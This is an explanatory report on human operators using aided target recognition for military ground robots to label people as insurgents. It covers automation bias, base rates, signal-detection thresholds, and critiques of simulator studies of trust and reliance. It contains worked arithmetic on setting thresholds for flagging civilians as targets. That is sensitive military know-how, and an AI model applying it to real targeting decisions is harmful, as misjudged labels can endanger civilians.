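# Automated target-classification aids for operators of military ground robots: how people use them to find insurgents

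## Ground robots, their operators and the aid that labels people

A ground robot, or unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), is a vehicle with no one aboard. A soldier drives it from a distance or it follows a route by itself. Its camera sends video to an operator, who watches the video and decides what to report or do. Some of these systems also run an aid, software that marks people or objects in the video as targets or non-targets. Armies call this aided target recognition (AiTR). When the targets are insurgents, who may dress like everyone else on the street, the aid labels each person "insurgent" or "non-insurgent", and the operator accepts or rejects the label.

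The aids get some labels wrong, and most of what researchers know about how operators handle wrong labels comes from simulators, often with students or other civilians as operators. Some of it comes from aircraft, sonar and headset tasks. The robots have also been used outside the laboratory. West (2026), in *ARX robot first to plug into British Army’s ASGARD network*, reported on a British exercise in Kenya where, according to the maker, a ground robot identified targets and kept watch over a supply route.

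### One mission, step by step

*Operator Workload and Heart-Rate Variability During a Simulated Reconnaisance Mission*, by Chen, Drexler and colleagues, describes the operator's job in unusual detail. The team, from the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida, presented the results in December 2008. Sixty-four students, some of them from the US Military Academy at West Point, took part in four missions of up to 20 minutes each. The robot existed only in a research simulator, which pairs an operator's control screen with simulated ground, air and surface robots, according to ACTIVE Laboratory's *MIX*.

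In the mission, the robot crosses a town along a planned route with four checkpoints. It drives itself and pauses at each checkpoint in the easier mode, but the operator steers it with a joystick in the harder one. Between checkpoints, the operator watches the video for enemy soldiers among the civilians and presses a "Threat Detected" button when one appears. At each checkpoint, the aid pans the camera across the area and lists the enemy and friendly targets it has found. The operator then plots each target on a digital map and fills in a spot report, a short description of what is there.

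Some of the students also listened to a stream of radio messages at the same time and had to answer, for each one, whether they had heard their own call sign. Some watched four moving gauges for the robot's batteries and pressed "Reset" whenever one entered the critical zone. A quarter of the students did both.

In the insurgent search task, which runs on the same simulator, the aid shows its labels on a map and the operator presses Accept or Reject for each. Other systems draw the marks directly onto the scene. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) covers these marks in headsets and in-vehicle displays.

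The operator who checks a label may see a poorer picture than the software used. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on target recognition, gives the example of software that receives 120 frames a second in 14-bit shades while the human watches 30 frames a second in 8-bit shades, with graphics overlaid. The same chapter describes a US program for sorting friend from foe among people on foot. In that program, "identifying" someone meant establishing that they carried a large weapon rather than a length of timber or a farm tool. A label that reads "insurgent" can therefore rest on much narrower evidence than the word suggests.

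### Why armies want the aid and keep the operator

*C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) described American soldiers searching drone feeds by eye, over large areas and for long periods. The Army said its target-recognition aid was meant to reduce fatigue, improve soldiers' grasp of the situation, and help them make faster and more accurate decisions. The project concerned small drones, but its leader said that earlier Army work on such aids had centred on ground platforms. Crews of armoured vehicles have a similar problem. *Army to rely heavily on artificial intelligence (AI) in crew stations* (Military & Aerospace Electronics) reported that the Army wanted AI assistants to ease their "sensory and cognitive overload".

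The 2008 experiment partly supports these hopes. Students reported lower workload when they had the aid. Among those who did every task at once with a self-driving robot, the average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 48.7 with the aid and 57.9 without it. The aid helped students find more targets only when they also had radio messages to answer. Averaged across the other conditions, these students found about 90% of the checkpoint targets with the aid and 82% without it, while students with no radio task did about as well either way (86% and 89%). The targets were soldiers and the non-targets were civilians, so the task was probably much easier than picking out insurgents.

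So the aid was useful when the operator was busy with the radio, but the radio also takes up attention the operator needs to catch the aid's mistakes. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, appears when several manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

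Armies nevertheless keep a person in the loop, partly by definition and partly by policy. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, "aided" means that a human is in the decision loop and the machine reduces that human's workload. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that the United States, among others, has a national policy to ensure human oversight of the use of force. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI, which asks that the people who use such systems understand their limits well enough to make judgments in context. Armies also have a practical reason to keep a person involved, since a second look by someone who makes different mistakes is very valuable, as the arithmetic further on shows.

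### The terms, on one street

Suppose the robot passes 100 people in a market, 5 of them insurgents. One insurgent has a rifle under his coat. If the aid labels him "insurgent", that is a hit. If it doesn't, that is a miss. Nearby, a plumber is carrying a length of pipe. If the aid labels him "insurgent", that is a false alarm, and if it labels him "non-insurgent", that is a correct rejection.

The base rate is the share of people in view who are targets, here 5%. Reliability is the share of the aid's labels that are correct, so an aid that labels 90 of these 100 people correctly has a reliability of 90%. The hit rate is the share of insurgents the aid flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of everyone else it flags. A hit rate means little by itself, because an aid that flagged everybody in the market would have a hit rate of 100%. Developers can move the threshold at which the aid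 flags someone so that it misses fewer insurgents but raises more false alarms, or the reverse.

The remaining terms, trust and reliance, describe the operator. Trust is the operator's belief that the aid will help. In their widely used review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See treat it as an attitude that matters when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers measure trust by questionnaire. For example, an operator may rate the aid highly after a morning of good labels. Reliance is acting on the aid's output, whether or not it is right, most plainly by pressing Accept. An operator with little trust in the aid may still press Accept because someone is calling on the radio. Lee and See keep attitude and behaviour separate for this sort of reason, since workload and self-confidence also affect what people do.

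Compliance is the part of reliance that appears when the aid flags a target, as when it marks the man in the coat and the operator reports him. Some researchers use "reliance" only for the other part. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler use it for the tendency to take no action as long as no alert appears, as when the operator lets the robot drive past everyone the aid has left unflagged.

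Over-reliance is accepting the aid's output when it is wrong, for example reporting the plumber as an insurgent when the video shows a pipe. Parasuraman and Riley called this "misuse" of automation and called the opposite failure, rejecting useful help, "disuse". Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the aid's real reliability. If the light fades and the aid drops from 90% to 55% correct, but the operator still expects nine correct labels in ten, the operator's trust is no longer calibrated.

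### What a flag is worth

An operator looking at a flagged person needs to know how likely it is that this person is an insurgent. Reliability does not answer that. Bayes' rule does. Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate:

P(insurgent, given a flag) = (*h* × *b*) / (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of all people in view who are flagged insurgents, and the denominator is the share who are flagged at all. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the aid flags on average 4.5 of the 5 insurgents in the market and 9.5 of the 95 other people, or 14 people in all. The chance that a given flag is right is 4.5 / 14, or 32%, so about two in three flagged people are innocent.

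The picture is quite different among the 86 people without a flag. On average only half an insurgent is among them, which makes 0.6%.

Many laboratory tasks make about half the people or objects targets, since a participant who meets an insurgent once in twenty tries gives the experimenter very little data per hour. With the same aid and 50 insurgents in the 100, the numbers change a lot:

| | 5 insurgents in 100 | 50 insurgents in 100 |
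|---|---|---|
| Hits | 4.5 | 45 |
| Misses | 0.5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 9.5 | 5 |
| Correct rejections | 85.5 | 45 |
| Insurgents among flagged people | 4.5 of 14 (32%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Insurgents among unflagged people | 0.5 of 86 (0.6%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Reliability | 90% | 90% |

The aid's reliability is 90% in both columns. A laboratory participant who believes that nine in ten flags are correct is right, but a soldier who believes the same in the market overestimates the chance that a flag is correct almost threefold, even though the software is the same. Reliability can also mislead because software that labelled everyone in the market "non-insurgent" would be 95% reliable, more than the aid, without ever finding an insurgent.

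Better software helps, but for nine flags in ten to be right in the market, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.5%. *Definitions and Performance Measures* also cautions that measured performance predicts future performance only as far as new data resembles the test data, and data from a new town may not. Staying on the screen does not make a flag more credible either. The chapter notes that in video a single rock could set off 30 false alarms a second, and those are one mistake repeated.

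Suppose the operator examines each of the 14 flagged people on the video and is as accurate as the aid, recognising 90% of insurgents and mistaking 10% of other people for insurgents. Suppose also that the operator's mistakes are independent of the aid's. The operator then confirms about 4 of the 4.5 insurgents and about 1 of the 9.5 others, so 81% of the people in the spot reports are insurgents, up from 32%. However, nearly one insurgent in five now escapes, compared with one in ten using the aid alone. Full independence is a generous assumption, since a man holding a rake at 200 metres might fool both. If the operator simply presses Accept every time, the share of insurgents in the reports stays at 32%.

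### Accepting wrong labels, rejecting right ones

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people do this while discounting information that contradicts the output. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong label, for example by reporting a plumber as an insurgent. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act on a man with a rifle in plain view because no alert came. Both errors are familiar from older automation in aviation and monitoring work. The report also finds evidence of the bias with newer AI, including in medical diagnosis, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

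The opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment even when the machine is more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues tried to measure both tendencies in 236 West Point cadets. Each cadet had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from three features of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. On the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make aversion by far the bigger problem.

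That second comparison looks unreliable. A cadet counted as following the advice only by switching answers. According to the paper, the count includes only trials where the AI contradicted the first answer, yet its 516 trials are almost exactly the number expected from all the easy rounds with AI advice. If the other trials were not in fact excluded, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly at first, and whose answer the AI confirmed, was counted as rejecting good advice. The 3.9% is too low for the same reason, since its denominator includes trials where the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, the paper's statistical model gave error rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

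The gap between the cadets and the public remains, which is encouraging about military training, though the public took the survey three years earlier. The rates are harder to apply to ground robots, because the cadets were judging still pictures of aircraft, had no radio to answer, and received advice that was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is constantly accurate, so a good aid on a quiet patrol might well produce a higher error rate.

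Trusting the aid too much or too little can endanger both civilians and soldiers. An operator who accepts a wrong "insurgent" label puts a civilian's position into a report that armed people may act on. Accepting a wrong "non-insurgent" label, or rejecting a correct "insurgent" one, lets the patrol drive up to an attacker. Rejecting a correct "non-insurgent" label can kill civilians. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgment instead.

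Checking every label takes time. If the operator spends half a minute on each of the 14 people flagged in the market, the checks take seven minutes, and missions in the 2008 experiment lasted at most 20 minutes. Meanwhile, radio calls keep coming in and nobody is watching the other 86 people.

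## The 2015 insurgent search experiment

Operators have to check the aid's labels while doing their other tasks, so a busy operator might accept more wrong labels. In 2015 a research team tested this idea with a simulated ground robot and an aid that marked insurgents on a map. The team concluded that busy people rely too heavily on a poor aid. The data support a weaker conclusion, mainly because of how the team measured reliance.

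### The task and the people

The experiment ran on the Mixed Initiative eXperimental (MIX) testbed, the same simulator as the 2008 reconnaissance missions. This time the robot always followed a fixed route by itself. One window showed the video from its camera, and another showed the aid's map, with the position of each combatant and the label the aid had given it. Participants watched the video for insurgents, compared what they saw with the map, and pressed Accept if they agreed with a label or Reject if they did not.

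The radio task was a listening exercise called the Coordinate Response Measure. Every participant had the call sign "Arrow". When a command for Arrow came over the radio, they had to press the touch-screen button with the right colour and number as quickly as possible.

Each participant did the search once as their only task and once with the radio, and the team varied the order. Each used only one version of the aid, which was 93%, 75% or 55% reliable and made one, four or seven errors respectively. An error was either an insurgent labelled "non-insurgent" or the reverse. The task paused three times during the search so that participants could rate their trust and workload and estimate the aid's reliability. These pauses may well have changed the results, because people who expect to be asked about reliability have a reason to keep track of the aid's mistakes, and soldiers on patrol are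 not prompted in this way.

The team recruited 28 men and 20 women aged 18 to 59. The paper mentions no military background, so they were probably civilians.

A quarter of the participants seem to be missing from the main results. The statistical tests of trust and reliance have 33 error degrees of freedom. With three groups, that figure is the number of people minus three, which implies 36 people, or 12 per group if the groups were equal. The workload test has 44 error degrees of freedom, which implies 47 people. The paper does not explain the difference.

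### What participants believed about the aid

| | 93% aid | 75% aid | 55% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Participants' estimate of its reliability | 84% | 64% | 60% |
| Trust score | 3.68 | 2.53 | 2.04 |

Participants underestimated the reliability of the two better aids by 9 and 11 points and overestimated that of the worst one by 5. They clearly trusted the 93% aid more than the others. Neither trust nor estimated reliability differed statistically significantly between the 75% and 55% aids, and the team concluded that people are insensitive to reliability once it is low.

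That is roughly right for estimated reliability. If each group had 12 people, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two estimates is about −3 to 13 points, while the real gap was 20. The evidence on trust is much weaker. The gap of 0.49 is about 0.7 standard deviations, which an experiment with groups of 12 would usually fail to detect, so participants may well have trusted the 75% aid more than the 55% one.

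Part of the misjudgment could come from the participants' own mistakes. Nobody tells an operator which labels are wrong, so the operator can only compare the aid's labels with their own judgment. Write *r* for the aid's reliability and *p* for the operator's own accuracy. If their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

P(agreement) = *r* × *p* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *p*)

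An operator who is right 90% of the time would agree with the 93% aid on about 84% of the labels, with the 75% aid on 70% and with the 55% aid on 54%. If operators treat every disagreement as an error by the aid, they will underrate a good aid even when they count perfectly. Participants' estimates matched the 84% figure for the 93% aid, but they put the 75% aid lower than 70% and the 55% aid higher than 54%. With only about 15 labels to go on, some may have settled on "a bit better than half".

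### Did the radio cause over-reliance?

The team measured reliance as the number of times a participant agreed with the aid. With the 55% aid, the average rose from 7.41 without the radio to 8.45 with it. The team reported a significant rise only for this aid. The radio did not affect participants' trust in the aid or their estimates of its reliability. The team attributed the rise to the radio using up attention that participants needed to evaluate the labels.

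The error counts suggest instead that the busy participants, those with the radio, did better. One wrong label at 93% accuracy, four at 75% and seven at 55% all imply 15 or 16 labels in total. The least accurate aid therefore got eight or nine labels right, and a participant who made no mistakes would have agreed with it eight or nine times. The average with the radio, 8.45, was within that range, while the average without the radio was below it.

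That would be the wrong conclusion too, though, because an agreement count does not separate right labels from wrong ones. Suppose there were 15 labels, eight of them right:

| Operator | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Agreements | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 8 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Accepts one wrong label, rejects one right one | 7 | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Flips a coin (on average) | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
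| Gets almost everything backwards | 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Accepts everything | 8 | 7 | 15 | 8 |

A perfect operator and a very poor one can both agree with the aid eight times. A count near 15 would have been good evidence of over-reliance, but the results were not close to that. The one extra agreement could be a wrong label that a distracted participant accepted, or equally a right label that the same participant would have rejected with more time to second-guess it.

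Over-reliance on the aid is possible, but the experiment does not show it. Neither the radio nor the aid's reliability had a significant effect on search performance. If every extra agreement had been a mistake, participants would have made about one more error in 15 decisions, and an experiment this small could easily miss that. The claim is based on the finding that the radio's effect on agreement depended on the aid's reliability, which was only narrowly significant. If there were no real effect, a result at least this strong would appear by chance about 4% of the time.

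The largest effect in the paper was on the same measure: people agreed more with more reliable aids. This was bound to happen, because even an operator who covered up the map's labels and judged everyone from the video alone would agree more often with the more reliable aid.

The radio task was also fairly light. Average workload went from 26 to 29 on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire whose scores normally run up to 100. The team thought harder or longer tasks might have produced stronger effects. That is plausible, but a stronger effect on agreement counts would be just as hard to interpret. Future experiments could avoid this problem by counting accepted wrong labels and rejected correct ones separately. They could also count missed insurgents separately from false alarms, as the same group's bomb-search study did a year later.

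### Can a poor aid be worse than none?

An aid that is 55% reliable on a two-way choice is barely better than guessing, and by a well-known rule of thumb it should do harm. In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon put the break-even point at about 70% reliability and found that people with a less reliable aid tend to do worse than people with no aid.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, describe how Wickens and Dixon arrived at the figure. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 experiments in which people did a task with and without an imperfect aid and could always see the raw data. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2 where an experiment tested several reliability levels. They fitted a straight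 line to the scores against the aids' reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein's team worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether its software for predicting aircraft conflicts was accurate enough to put in front of more controllers. They saw a flaw in the scoring, which is that a trivial difference can count as 1 in a large experiment while a big one counts as 0 in a small experiment. So they used effect size instead, meaning the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, some of them new, they got this line:

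effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The line crosses zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval now runs from 39% to 72%. For a 55% reliable aid, the line gives an effect of about −0.7, which would be a substantial loss, but this is an extrapolation because no aid in the data was less than 60% reliable. Rein and colleagues also found that only two of the 12 studies showed any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar flight simulations, in which the aided job was not the participants' main task. Without those two studies, there is no break-even point to estimate. In an artificial visual search task, an aid with 67% reliability produced some of the largest gains in the set. The one combat identification experiment, which used students, found improvements with both 75% and 88% reliable aids, but only the improvement with the 88% aid was significant.

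The 2015 experiment cannot test the 70% claim directly, because nobody searched without an aid. Participants with the 55% aid did not search significantly worse than those with the 93% aid. If the claim held strongly for this task, one might have expected a visible gap between the two groups.

Two later experiments tested less reliable aids. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) gave people a yes-or-no detection task, either alone or with an aid that was 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance. In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues asked people to recognise types of vehicle, which is closer to a soldier's job. They put the break-even reliability at around 55%. Performance was slightly worse with their 50% aid, but not significantly.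 The 90% aid saved time but did not make answers more accurate overall, apparently because people switched to an all-or-none approach to its advice.

A bad aid can do harm even though the operator can ignore it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, an aviation paper, gives the usual explanation. People depend on an aid less as its reliability falls, but below roughly 75% they may still depend on it when they would do better to ignore it. An operator with a second task also has a good reason to keep using a bad aid, because checking everything personally takes time away from that task. That would fit the two flight studies.

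How much an operator stands to gain or lose is easy to work out in a simple case. Take someone who identifies 90% of people correctly without help, in a task where half of the people are insurgents, with an aid whose mistakes are independent of the operator's. The best strategy is to demand less evidence before agreeing with the aid than before overruling it, and to widen that difference as the aid gets better. Under the standard signal detection model, the operator's accuracy would then rise from 90% to:

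- 90.1% with a 55% aid
- 91.8% with a 75% aid
- 96.2% with a 93% aid

Ignoring the 55% aid barely lowers performance, while ignoring the 93% aid lowers it by six points. Bartlett and McCarley's participants gave too little weight to every aid, which was nearly right for the 60% aid but lost much of the benefit of the best one. The flat search results in 2015 might have the same cause. If participants relied mostly on what they saw in the video, the 93% aid could not have helped them much, and the bigger problem in the experiment would be disuse of a good aid.

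For an army buying such an aid, 70% reliability is not a safe minimum. Reliability alone is also a bad basis for setting one, since software that never flags anybody can score highly where insurgents are rare. Nobody has a better measure yet. Rein and colleagues tried the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of alerts that are correct, but none reliably predicted whether an aid would help.

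### Expectations, and a second robot

Operators also differ in what they expect from a machine before they start. Psychologists call the belief that automation works more or less flawlessly the "perfect automation schema." It combines high expectations of how well automation performs with all-or-none thinking, the idea that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all.

Two members of the 2015 team later ran three studies of the schema, published together in 2019. In the first two, people worked with a robot in a simulator. The third surveyed F-16 pilots about a system that takes over the controls when the jet is about to hit the ground. In all three, people with high expectations reported more trust. All-or-none thinking showed no such link, which is mildly reassuring because a soldier who dismissed the aid after its first mistake would lose the benefit of all its later correct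 labels.

People who expect automation to be trustworthy can still notice its errors. In a baggage-screening experiment, 225 participants searched 200 X-ray images for weapons with an aid of varying reliability. Those with high expectations of automation responded more strongly to changes in the aid's reliability than others did. In a small experiment like the one in 2015, with about 12 people per group, two or three extra people with high expectations in one group could noticeably shift its average trust score.

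Trust in one aid can also depend on the other aids used with it. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, simulated a search-and-rescue mission in which ground robots went through an office building. The video clips showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. In the main experiment, participants received recommendations at the same time from two teammates, whom they believed to be two people, two similar robots or two different robots.

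Participants adjusted their trust and reliance to how good each teammate was. But when one teammate was more reliable than the other, each one affected how reliable participants thought the other was and how much they relied on it. The size and direction of this bias depended on the kinds of teammates involved. Ross also found that people were less likely to agree with a human teammate who had made an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same error.

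Trained pilots may do something similar. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust* covered an experiment on a "pull-down effect", in which an unreliable drone lowers trust in the others. Lyons, one of the researchers, cautioned that the sample was small and that others needed to replicate the result.

This could become a practical problem for a ground-robot operator who also has a second feed on the screen. If a drone's aid keeps labeling farm tools as rifles, the operator may start rejecting correct labels from the ground robot's aid. This could not happen in the 2015 experiment because each participant had only one aid.

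### Military operators

Most of the people in these experiments were not soldiers. The US Army's aeromedical research laboratory has run two studies with people who do similar work for a living. In both, the link between reliability, trust and behaviour is weaker than the civilian results suggest.

Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 Army drone operators with an average of about six years of experience in the Army's own flight simulator. Each spent an hour controlling the camera of a simulated Gray Eagle, a large surveillance drone, and looking for a high-value target in an area full of civilians. Meanwhile, a made-up target identification system alerted them to enemy armoured personnel carriers and gave a grid location. The operators had to look, then confirm or deny the vehicle in a spot report before the alert disappeared.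 The system was 90% accurate for half of the operators and 70% accurate for the other half, and its errors were false alarms.

The team wanted a reliable way to raise or lower operators' trust in a system, to use in research on fatigue. The attempt failed because the two groups gave nearly the same answers on both trust questionnaires. The team had planned for a difference of one standard deviation, but the actual difference was less than 0.2. In the 2015 experiment, the trust scores for the 93% and 75% aids were about 1.6 standard deviations apart.

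Some of that contrast may be due to chance, since the pandemic cut recruitment from a planned 34 operators to 22, which makes the 0.2 very uncertain. The contrast may also have other causes. The drone operators rated their trust once, at the end, while the 2015 volunteers had to think about the aid's reliability several times during the experiment. The drone operators were also looking for a more important target, and checking an alert against the camera picture may have been so routine for them that they barely noticed a few more false alarms.

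Wilson and colleagues did find differences on two individual questions. Operators with the 90% system rated it as more consistent and were more inclined to believe it over themselves when in doubt. The team also reported that accuracy affected trust most among the most tired operators. That would be useful to know, because all of them took part in the evening after a duty day of 12 hours or more. But splitting 22 operators by two accuracy levels and three fatigue levels leaves fewer than four per group on average. The printed fatigue bands (0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 3 to 4) also omit scores between 2 and 3. The finding is best treated as a hypothesis for another experiment.

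The other study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), measured the behaviour of 17 Army aviators as they worked on four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They could hand any task to the automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance on that task dropped too far. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes each, two with automation that was 90% reliable and two with automation that was 70% reliable.

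Aviators who scored higher on a general questionnaire about trusting automation also reported more trust in this particular system, but neither score was related to how long they left the automation on. Reliability made no significant difference either, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that both reliability levels may have seemed "good enough". Use did vary by task. The aviators chose to switch on the automation in 59 of 68 cases for resource management, 51 for tracking, 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring.

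This result is weaker evidence against trust questionnaires than it looks. With 17 participants, a simple correlation must be nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and behaviour. The automation also failed differently from a target-recognition aid. The team made it less reliable by changing how fast it responded and how closely it kept a task within limits, so participants had no wrong labels to catch. Still, if trust strongly affected behaviour in these participants, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, the study should probably have found some sign of it.

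The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busier, whatever they thought of the automation. Similarly, in the 2015 experiment, the radio increased agreement with the 55% aid without changing trust. But following the prompts was often sensible for the aviators. Their scores rose by about one point for every extra 10% of the time that the automation was on, although it did not make the work feel easier.

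## False alarms against missed targets: Army crew-station and bomb-search experiments

The 2015 experiment counted false alarms and misses together, as is done in any single reliability figure. Suppose two aids each label 100 people on a street, 20 of them insurgents, and each gets 10 labels wrong. Both aids are 90% reliable, even if one makes only false alarms and the other makes only misses.

| | Aid with 10 false alarms | Aid with 10 misses |
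|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 90% | 90% |
| People flagged | 30 | 10 |
| Insurgents among flagged people | 20 of 30 (67%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Insurgents among unflagged people | 0 of 70 (0%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |

With the false-alarm aid, the operator should check every flag and can ignore everyone else. An operator using the miss aid should search the 90 people it didn't flag instead of checking the flags. Knowing only that an aid is "90% reliable", an operator can't tell which to do.

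### Where to set the threshold

Whether an aid tends to raise false alarms or miss targets depends on its threshold for flagging people. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard model, in which the evidence varies along a single scale. The ranges for targets and non-targets overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

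The best threshold follows from comparing expected costs. With *b* again as the base rate, write *L* for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the aid's evidence would be if the person were an insurgent than if not. Leaving the person unflagged risks a miss, and flagging the person risks a false alarm. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

*L* > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

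The harm of an error is how much worse it is than the correct decision, so a miss is compared with a hit. The threshold rises when insurgents are rare and falls when misses are more harmful.

If 20 of the 100 people on the street are insurgents and a commander judges a miss to be ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is (0.8 / 0.2) × (1 / 10) = 0.4. The aid should then flag anyone with more than a 9% chance of being an insurgent, even when the evidence fits a bystander somewhat better.

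How many errors that produces depends on how well the software separates the two groups. If the evidence is normally distributed and the software could reach a 90% hit rate with a 10% false-alarm rate, then at a threshold of 0.4 it would miss about 1 insurgent and flag about 14 other people, for a reliability of 85%. If the developers treated both errors as equally bad, the threshold would be 4, and the aid would miss 4.6 insurgents and flag 2.7 other people, for a reliability of 93%. But by the commander's weights, the errors at the more reliable setting are twice as bad (49 units against 24).

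Deciding how to weigh false alarms against missed targets is hard. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of underwater mine detection, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) note that designers set target-recognition systems to flag liberally to reduce the risk of missing a target. That makes sense when a false alarm leads to a second look at a rock, but on a street it could get a civilian killed. The harm from an error also varies greatly, since a missed insurgent may walk home or blow up a truck. Lynn and colleagues point out that work on signal detection typically ignores this variation.

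The formula also assumes that the operator's behavior doesn't change. If 14 wrong flags make an operator stop checking flags, the calculation above is wrong.

### The case that false alarms are worse

Psychologists long had a simple account of how operators react to an aid's errors. False alarms reduce compliance, because operators who have had too many of them respond to alerts slowly or not at all. Misses reduce reliance, which here means the operator's willingness to do nothing while the aid gives no alert. After misses, operators go back to watching the raw picture and neglect other work.

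Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this account in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* with 32 University of Illinois students. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its permitted range. Some had no aid, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was 60% reliable and made either only false alarms or only misses. The researchers told the students with the imperfect aid which kind of error to expect.

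False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds with the miss-prone aid and 0.82 seconds with no aid. They also reported failures less accurately than students with no aid. They tracked the target worse than students with a perfect aid even while the alarm was silent, so the false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid did not differ significantly from those with no aid in how quickly or accurately they reported failures.

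The misses looked so harmless because the miss-prone aid rarely sounded. Over 80 trials it sounded 8 times, while the false-alarm-prone aid sounded 72 times. Students with the miss-prone aid behaved almost as if they had no aid, and went along with only 5% of its misses. Students with the other aid went along with 35% of its false alarms. The task also had only one gauge, so everyone knew where to look, an advantage that a soldier watching a whole street doesn't have.

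### One soldier as gunner and robot operator

The US Army Research Laboratory studied a harder job, in which a gunner also operates a ground robot. The Army was planning an armoured vehicle with a commander, a driver and a gunner, but no dedicated operator for the platoon's robot. A computer model of the crew's workload suggested that the gunner could operate it, but in some runs the modelled gunner stopped searching for targets in order to deal with the robot.

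The laboratory then ran three simulator experiments. In the first, people doing both jobs found fewer targets around their own vehicle than people doing only the gunner's job. In the second, an aid that cued the gunner to every enemy without error improved performance on all the tasks. However, participants spotted fewer civilians, whom the aid did not cue, because people stop looking where the aid isn't pointing.

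*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (2008) reports the third experiment, in which Chen and Terrence made the aid unreliable. Twenty-four students at the University of Central Florida each completed three missions of about 15 minutes in a simulated vehicle that followed a set route past ten enemies and ten civilians. Participants had to engage the enemies and call out the civilians. They also looked for targets through the robot and answered a question roughly every 33 seconds, such as which direction the enemy was from the robot.

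The aid helped only with the gunner's job. It showed an enemy's direction with a dot at one of eight positions around a diagram of the vehicle and, at the same time, a buzz against the participant's abdomen from one of eight vibrating pads on a belt. For half of the participants, the aid cued all ten enemies but also gave eight false alarms. For the other half, it gave no false alarms but cued only two of the ten enemies. The team counted both versions as 60% reliable across the ten enemies and ten occasions with no enemy.

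Depending on the mission, the robot task was to watch video from a self-driving robot, to watch the video and also examine still images from the robot's scans, or to drive the robot with a joystick.

| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Enemies found near the vehicle** | | |
| Watching robot video | 78% | 61% |
| Also examining images | 55% | 53% |
| Driving the robot | 64% | 50% |
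| **Civilians spotted near the vehicle** (average) | 36% | 49% |
| **Targets found through the robot** | | |
| Watching robot video | 91% | 91% |
| Also examining images | 64% | 74% |
| Driving the robot | 77% | 64% |

Gunners found more enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid, contrary to the gauge experiment. The team did not report a significant overall difference, and with 12 people per aid the experiment could have detected only a large one. But the direction makes sense, because a gunner who followed every cue from the false-alarm-prone aid would find all ten enemies, with a wasted look about every two minutes. Following every cue from the miss-prone aid would lead to only two, so the gunner would have to search in all directions for the rest. That search may be why the miss-prone group spotted more civilians.

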